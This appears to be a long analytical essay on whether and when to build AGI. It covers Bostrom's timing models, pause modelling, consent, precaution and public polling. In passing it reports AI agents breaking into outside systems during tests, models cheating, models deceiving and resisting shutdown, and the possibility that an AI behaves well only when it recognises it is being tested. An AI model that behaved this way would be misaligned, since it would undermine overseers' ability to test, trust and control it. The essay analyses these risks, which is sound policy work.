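An impersonal view also counts the welfare of possible future people. If their lives matter as much as ours and AI brings only wealth, Jones's cut-off falls towards zero as the discounting disappears, because a finite gain can't make up for risking an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the cut-off, which can exceed 90%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the extra people eventually outweigh almost any risk.

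Jones replies that the result doesn't depend on endless population growth. If a fixed number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, the population would double once and then level off, and a planner who didn't discount future welfare would still accept a risk of up to 50%. The argument still requires room for twice as many people. If the Earth could support only a fixed number, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total welfare in any year would be the same as before. Someone who cares only about that total would have no reason to risk extinction for longer lives. The 29% is therefore much easier to defend on behalf of people alive today than all future generations.

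Discounting can also make an enormous loss look small. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with a discount rate of 3% a year and risk aversion of 1.5, the certain extinction of humanity in 196 years is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. People may discount at that rate when they save for retirement, but it is strange to apply it to the lives of their descendants.

One good reason to discount the future is that it may never happen. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate a person's own chance of dying from humanity's chance of extinction. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but children are no protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner show that in a stable population whose members care about their descendants as much as themselves, the risk of extinction makes people discount the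 future, but their own risk of dying does not. They infer that people who take the risk of extinction seriously will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

For example, suppose a project would remove a 1% chance of extinction this year. If the risk is 0.1% every year afterwards, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, so the project saves 10 years on average. If the later risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect only about 100 more years, and the same project saves one year on average.

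This probably does not explain why governments neglect such risks. In the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, people discount the future by about 33% a year on average, so adding another percentage point for the risk of extinction would hardly change their behaviour. The paradox weakens if people believe that a measure will lower the risk permanently, because the longer expected future makes the measure more valuable. In the same example, cutting the later risk from 1% a year to 0.1% would add about 900 years to humanity's expected future.

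## Is it better to build now, later or never?

Jones's models cover whether to adopt AI but give little guidance on when. If safety research is making AGI less dangerous, people could turn down a large risk today and accept a smaller one in ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how long they should wait. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make people worry that AI could cause human extinction, so many readers were surprised that he now finds a strong case for hurrying. In the paper, he considers only the interests of people already alive.

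### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but without it her disease will kill her. Likewise, nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 years as long as *p* is below 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only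 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% is far above Jones's cut-offs for longer life, partly because 1,400 years is so long and partly because the model counts every year equally. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as only 33 and the 40 years as 18, so the cut-off falls to 44%. The simple model also treats a coin toss between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately as a fair bet. Few people would take it, as Bostrom acknowledges, and his later models allow for this.

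### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *k* per year, so that *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*kt*). A launch in year *t* then gives people an average of

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁

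more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 + *kp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The left side is the benefit of waiting one more year, which consists of a year of ordinary life and a slightly better chance of getting the 1,400 years. The right side is the cost, since people may die that year and miss whatever the launch would have given them. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

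*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Suppose the risk is 50% and *k* is 0.1. At first, each year of waiting gains about 71 years of life per person and loses 17.5. As the risk falls, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, until the two are equal at a risk of 19%, after about 9.5 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people in the model die before the launch.

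If *k* is 1, people should wait about three years, until the risk is 2.4%. If *k* is 0.01, they shouldn't wait at all, because *p** is 69% and the risk is already below that. So both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the launch fairly safe, and slow progress reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths. Starting from 50%, waiting pays only if *k* is above about 0.024, and the longest wait, at a *k* of about 0.08, is still less than ten years. (Bostrom's table has one slip. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

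In this model, never building is the best choice only if the risk is above 97% and safety research achieves almost nothing. Even at a risk of 99%, it is better to launch after about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 years, but it spreads deaths evenly over life, when most people die old. Only about 0.75% of the world's people die each year. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, to perhaps 1% in the 2040s. If we put 1% into the rule, with *k* at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, people should wait until the risk falls to about 8%, which takes 18 years instead of 9.5. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend quite heavily on a death rate that is too high for the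 next few decades.

His other refinements matter less when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then 9.4 years, and discounting at 3% lengthens it to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years, and if extra years gradually lose their value, it then rises to 8.4. But when safety progress is slow, small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once without discounting, but to wait 29 years with discounting at 3%.

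### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom then separates the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. In one scenario, the risk that AGI kills everyone falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 50% would fall to 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The best policy in this scenario is to wait 1.3 years after building AGI and then release it, with the risk still at 26%.

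It can even be better to reach AGI sooner and then pause before launching it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Developers could take the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 20%. If they were able to build AGI immediately, they could instead pause for 1.3 years and launch at 26%. In Bostrom's model, the second plan is better.

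The result also depends on the death rate. If 2.5% of people died each year, an average of 72% of those now alive would reach the new era if developers hurried, compared with 68% if they took their time. At actual death rates, hurrying would let fewer people reach it, about 73% compared with 76%. Discounting and the hope of a better life after the launch still favour hurrying, but the choice is much closer.

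The case for this kind of pause also depends on AGI being harmless until somebody launches it, but AI agents have already broken into outside systems during tests. Bostrom admits that real deployment would be gradual and considers that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, the best pause at an initial risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

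Better medicine would instead justify a longer pause. If people could already expect to live 1,400 years without launching AGI, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years with a lower discount rate. This strengthens the case for narrow AI, since a system that helped slow ageing would save lives and also give people a reason to wait until AGI was safer. Bostrom treats longer lifespans as a variation on his model and doesn't estimate how likely they are, which is a serious omission because his argument relies so much on people dying of old age.

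So far, the model has assumed that developers know the risk. In another version, they know only that it is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and they learn more from safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 5% risk is therefore nearly five times as likely to pass as one with an 80% risk, but a pass hardly distinguishes a risk of 10% from one of 20%. The best plan is now to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. In the scenario with AGI five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by two years but slightly increase the risk.

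Real tests may be less informative than these, because a dangerous AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave well. Developers also have to be willing to act when an AI fails.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want it sooner

The best time to launch differs from person to person. If the initial risk is 50%, *k* is 0.1 and the death rate is constant, as Bostrom assumes, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Someone with ten years left should want to launch almost at once, because they will probably die before the risk falls very far. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

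Many philosophers and economists think that policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this would make the best launch date earlier. People in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so they have less time to wait.

One might argue for a much later date on the grounds that someone who has had 70 good years has had a full life, and that the young deserve the same chance before anyone puts it at risk. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Old people may also want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks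 this is roughly offset by young people who may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

The argument about the poor is weaker, because it assumes they would get the treatments, and many of them still don't get the measles vaccine. If rejuvenation reached one person in ten and everyone else still had 40 years left, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the cut-off for an immediate launch would be 77%. But the other nine in ten would have taken the same risk of death for no extra life.

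### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom has been one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. His first complaint is that it ignores future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them out. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom promote a case for speed and then, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one assumption implies.

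Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, but that it may be part of a better one, and that it helps to study one part of a complicated problem at a time. Similarly, a patient may want to know the odds even though they don't settle her decision. One reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that was plausible.

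Häggström's complaint is fair to the extent that "swift to harbor" sounds like advice, and the paper offers it as a possible practical upshot right after denying that the analysis supports any particular policy. But it is reasonable to study one moral view by itself, and the paper states in its subtitle that it concerns "existing people".

Another reader of the forum version pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. If a medieval king had a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone, then under the simple model he should use it. His subjects would get an average of 70 years each, more than they could expect otherwise. But if he had used it, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. Someone who counts only existing people can accept this, because people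 who never exist lose nothing, but most of us would be glad that the king refused.

A related charge is that the model would trade 97% of people for the other 3%. Bostrom says in a footnote that the model's risk figure could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the simple model favours launching. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone looks even worse if the future matters at all, because in the first case the survivors could rebuild.

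He replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that his later models take more into account. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery in which somebody kills people from letting technology advance. Both points have some force. But launching is still the better choice under the later models at risks of around 20%, and killing 1.6 billion people to prolong everyone else's lives is also monstrous. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less helpful to a company deciding whether to launch a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone.

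### If future people count

On an impersonal view, a year's delay matters very little compared with the whole future of humanity. Bostrom himself argued this in 2003. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, his reasoning was that the future could hold far more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would do more good than saving billions of people through faster progress.

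The waiting rule shows how much difference this makes. If humanity's survival is what matters, *m*₀ should be the yearly chance of extinction without AGI, not the yearly chance that a person dies. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and that a successful launch would remove it. The table compares the two views, starting from a 50% risk.

| Rate at which the risk falls (*k*) | Existing people only | All future people |
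|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Launch now, at 50% | Wait 170 years, until 9% |
| 0.1 | Wait 9.5 years, until 19% | Wait 39 years, until 1% |
| 1 | Wait 3 years, until 2.4% | Wait 6 years, until 0.1% |

On one view, slow safety progress is a reason to launch immediately, while on the other it is a reason to wait for many generations. The case for a long wait depends on the world being fairly safe without AGI. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1% instead of 0.1%, the 39-year wait would shrink to 17 years.

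Even modest concern for the future makes a large difference. With *k* at 0.1, someone who would give up a tenth of her own life expectancy for later generations could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, which would lower the risk from 19% to 7%. Most people probably fall between the two columns of the table, so this case may be more useful than either extreme.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that Bostrom's original argument was about disasters that end all intelligent life, such as a huge asteroid strike. An AI that killed everyone might continue to exist. That would be a consolation only if the AI had experiences or goals worth caring about, and nobody knows that it would.

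### When a pause lowers the risk

All these results depend on *k*, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's judgement, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating the top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control.

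Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of developing a stronger one, which comes with each advance. A pause stops the second danger but prolongs the first. Early in the 18 months, pausing is well worth it because the current model is fairly safe and whatever researchers learn will protect people from all the later ones. A 12-month pause at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computers that normally improve AI do safety research instead. Later, pausing helps less because the current model is itself dangerous and there is less left for the new knowledge to protect. An extra month of pause stops helping between months 15 and 17, depending on how much computing power goes to safety research.

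An early pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer afterwards moves more quickly through the stages at which its models are most dangerous. Without safety progress, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it. This result assumes that the same advance is no more dangerous when made faster. If it is more dangerous, even an early pause could raise the overall risk.

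Slowing down can be worse than stopping. If developers cut the share of computing power they use to improve AI from 50% to about 8%, the 18 months become 30, and they spend longer with every dangerous model. If safety research achieved nothing, the slowdown would add 5 points to the risk.

Gan credits this way of accounting for risk to the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology lasts ten years, with a 1% chance of disaster each year and another 5% from the advances made during it. Going through it twice as fast cuts the first risk from about 10% to 5% and leaves the second unchanged. In earlier work, Aschenbrenner also argued that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could get humanity through such a stage sooner and raise its chance of long-run survival. This argument for speed is good if most of the danger comes from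 time spent at a given level of technology, but poor if most comes from the advances, because hurrying then avoids little danger and leaves less time for safety research.

Bostrom wants the pause to come late, once AGI exists, whereas Gan's main scenario favours an early one. They disagree about how much safety research benefits from stronger models. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Even then, starting the pause in month 9 lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for starting at once. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a developer that misjudged its position could easily pause too late. An early pause seems safer unless developers can tell quite precisely how close they are.

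A regulator might promise both to cap the monthly danger and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. Gan shows that with a cap of about 5% a month for the whole industry, no policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. One policy keeps both if safety research is at least 69% as productive. Developers would spend a year on safety research alone, then follow the original path of development while putting all their spare computing power into safety. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

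Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a different argument for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns over time whether a new technology is harmful, and some of the harm is irreversible, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology gradually. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 a year for 20 years or a permanent loss of 100. Adopting it now is worth 50 on average. If a year's wait would reveal which it is, waiting is worth 95 on average, because people lose only one year of benefits if the technology is good and avoid the loss if it is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth, if the possible damage grows with its productivity.

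This argument applies to AGI only if people learn something by waiting, because otherwise they take the same gamble later. Nobody can learn from extinction, so the lessons would have to come from tests, weaker systems or research.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes with less public oversight. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden leap when somebody restarts development. A pause might also become a permanent ban, particularly if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

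These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and some of them are unlikely to occur together. For example, a pause that developers easily evade is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. He also says that failed campaigns may still help, because governments may fund more safety research as a compromise.

The benefits and risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead to take extra precautions. That needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and of driving the work into the military. An international ban could prevent some of these problems if countries can agree on one and enforce it, but it is also the most likely to become permanent. When Bostrom wrote the paper, the leading companies were a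 few months apart, so a company pausing alone could have gained a few months at most.

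## Who may accept such a risk for everyone?

The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison can hear the odds and refuse. Anyone who launched AGI would be more like a surgeon who operates on everyone in the world without asking, on the grounds that the average patient should gain. Most people would call that surgeon a criminal even if the calculation were right. An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses across people, and its result is the same whether or not any of them consented.

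People do impose risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never gave permission, and most of us accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and an injured pedestrian can sue. AGI is much harder to justify this way. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a risk of roughly 0.12% per person over a decade. The 5% chance of catastrophe reported in the big survey of AI researchers is about 40 times as large. Nobody could avoid it by moving to another country, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. People who would never get the new treatments would run the same risk as the company's shareholders.

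Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work, because a single objector could then veto AGI, and the same rule would let one person veto an airport. Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. But if two-thirds of humanity said yes, about 2.7 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't agreed to. Democracies sometimes put unwilling people's lives at risk, most obviously through conscription, though usually to meet a danger that already exists. Supporters of AGI can argue that disease and old age are existing dangers too.

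### Refusing has victims too

Someone with early Alzheimer's disease never agreed to a ban on AGI, can't opt out of it and may die because of it. If lack of consent rules out building AGI, it seems to rule out refusing to build it as well. If AGI would halve the world's death rate, about 30 million more people would die each year without it. Over 13 years, that is about as many as the expected deaths from a 5% chance of killing eight billion people.

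One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This is a good defense of a company that decides not to build AGI, since nobody owes the world an invention. It is a weaker defense of a government ban, which stops other people from trying to save lives. Regulators who keep a promising drug off the market face the same objection. It may matter more that people can lift a ban they come to regret, although this doesn't help anyone who dies before then.

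No policy has everyone's agreement, so consent alone can't settle the matter. Even in Bostrom's model, the old and the young disagree about when to launch. But the lack of consent is a good reason not to leave the decision to the few companies able to build AGI, whose staff and investors would probably gain far more from it than most people.

### What citizens would pay for their own safety

Elected governments have a better claim to decide. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should act on the costs their own citizens would accept, not on the enormous number of people who might live in the distant future. If the loss of those future people outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care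 to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove it from office.

Shulman and Thornley then argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one. They expect a package of preventive measures to cost less than $400 billion and lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to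 Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone would justify the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, but the package would still break even at about 0.06. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The calculation is therefore a good argument for spending more on prevention, but it isn't directly about whether to build AGI.

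Jones used the same method to price a 1% risk from AI at $100,000 per American, which is probably too low. US agencies get such values mainly from the extra pay workers receive for slightly more dangerous jobs. Those workers chose their jobs, and most would want far more than 100 times the extra pay to accept 100 times the risk.

A government that follows its citizens' preferences won't always be cautious. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures and longer lives, and voters might accept some risk to get them. Voters may also care about future generations. If each American would pay $5 a year for their sake, Shulman and Thornley think the government should spend that $1.65 billion a year, perhaps on refuges. But Americans are about 4% of the people AGI could kill, so a government that did what its citizens wanted could still be risking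 everyone else's lives.

### The precautionary principle

International law might protect people who have no vote in the matter. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law. It holds that when something may cause serious and irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive measures. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, but admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Unlike Shulman and Thornley's method, the principle doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of disaster.

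The standard objection, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous, is that a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because precautions can also cause serious and irreversible harm. If AGI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, the strict version would require governments both to stop AGI and to build it. People tend to miss the contradiction because they are thinking about only one of the dangers.

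A weaker version avoids this problem. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. That is hard to dispute, but deciding which measures are cost-effective still requires the estimates that the principle seemed to avoid.

Defenders could instead apply the strict version only to extinction, since nobody could make up for it, but the answer would still depend on how likely each possible cause of extinction is. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% if people build AGI by 2120, and the chance of one from engineered pandemics over the next century at 3%. On those figures, refusing AGI would be safer even if AGI could prevent every pandemic. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI could reach the opposite conclusion.

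### A ban until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would make public consent an explicit condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

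The statement is very short, which probably helped it attract such a varied group, but it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which public has to agree or how to measure that agreement. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could build AGI without breaking the ban.

At the launch, Anthony Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK ..." His claim about humanity rests on the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults.

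### What Americans say

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes that poll. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would be far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Then 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 16% would leave it to normal business or develop it as fast as possible.

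People were slightly more open to "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% of respondents would never allow it and 40% would wait for proof of safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including those who would leave the matter to normal business.

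Later polls found similar unease. In a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from the same month, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruited their panels by random sampling, which are usually more reliable than panels of volunteers, but their questions were about AI in general.

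CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most of the 2,051 adults in a September 2026 YouGov poll wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely.

### How wording changes the answers

The best evidence on how wording affects answers is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from an online volunteer panel. Voters preferred a ban on AI more powerful than today's by 63% to 17% when the only alternative was no regulation, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The ban would last only until research proved such systems safe. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That policy is similar enough to the ban, though not identical, that a campaigner could truthfully report either very high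 or very low support for waiting.

The poll reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* is hard to interpret. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 68% were in favour and 25% against. Voters who supported only one of these measures had to give a single answer covering both. Support might also have been much lower if the question had offered mandatory standards as an alternative.

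Questions about extinction show a similar pattern. YouGov gave nearly 52,000 Americans a list of possible fears, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. AI going rogue and destroying civilisation was the least chosen, at 27%, while 64% chose job losses. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. But 66% told Bryson Gillette that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These answers are consistent, since people can think extinction is unlikely and still see it as a good reason not to develop such AI.

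Mentioning China also affects the answers. Most people in the CBS News poll said the United States must develop AI faster than China. But in the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competing with China highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, 80% said yes and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible.

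Full-speed development is unpopular however pollsters ask about it, but these polls don't show what risk people would accept. None of the questions gave a probability of extinction and asked whether a benefit such as a cure for cancer would be worth that risk. All the respondents were also American.

Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to a survey by Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company.

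### What AI developers expect

Consent ought to be informed, and AI developers expect a very different future from the one most people expect. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and Morning Consult polled 10,980 US adults for comparison. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. (A second poll of the public in September gave 44%.)

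The two groups largely agreed about current AI. About a quarter of each thought it could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff thought AI would do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Most staff also thought American unemployment would pass 12% in 2030, whereas most workers expected no more than about 8%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

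These are forecasts, not opinions about whether to build AGI, and Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in AI's success. But if the forecasts are right, most Americans underestimate how much AI could soon help them and how much it could disrupt their lives. Their current opinions may then be a poor guide to what they would accept if they knew more.

Better-informed people wouldn't necessarily be more willing to take the risk. Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. Among those who scored highest, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and try to avoid being shut down, so the high scorers may simply have heard the most about its dangers.

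## Can one country or company refuse if others go on?

Even a well-informed public that refused AGI might get it anyway, because a company or country that stops can't make the others stop. Many AI developers give this as a reason to keep going, arguing that if AGI is coming regardless, careful people should build it first. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb reasoned similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

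The argument works only if others can build AGI, they are less careful, and a careful builder can make the outcome safer by being ahead.

### Would somebody else build it?

The argument seems plausible at first for a single company. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would probably soon reach the same point Anthropic would have reached.

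The effect of the whole United States stopping is less clear, because followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think such a country would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, since it would have less and less to copy as the gap closed. To fit both figures, Gan has to assume that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. Nobody has measured this share, but if it is even roughly right, the leader would slow its rival down a lot by stopping.

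If the United States and China both refused, hardly anyone else could soon take their place. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. So "somebody else will build it" is a good argument when a company makes it, a weaker one when the American government does, and a poor one when the two governments make it together.

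### Are the leaders more careful?

It probably matters who builds AGI. In Gray Swan's tests, some companies' models cheated far more often than others'. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. A developer can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough, and even the most careful one will lose control of AGI if nobody knows how to control it.

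The fear of authoritarian governments is different, because they might control AGI and use it to oppress people. That is a good reason to want democracies to be ahead, but only if whoever is ahead can control what they build.

Nearly every developer can also believe that it is the safest, though they can't all be right. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their part in the race this way.

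In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for leading because he thinks a leading company has more influence over other companies' practices. He says Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to get other companies to copy them. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

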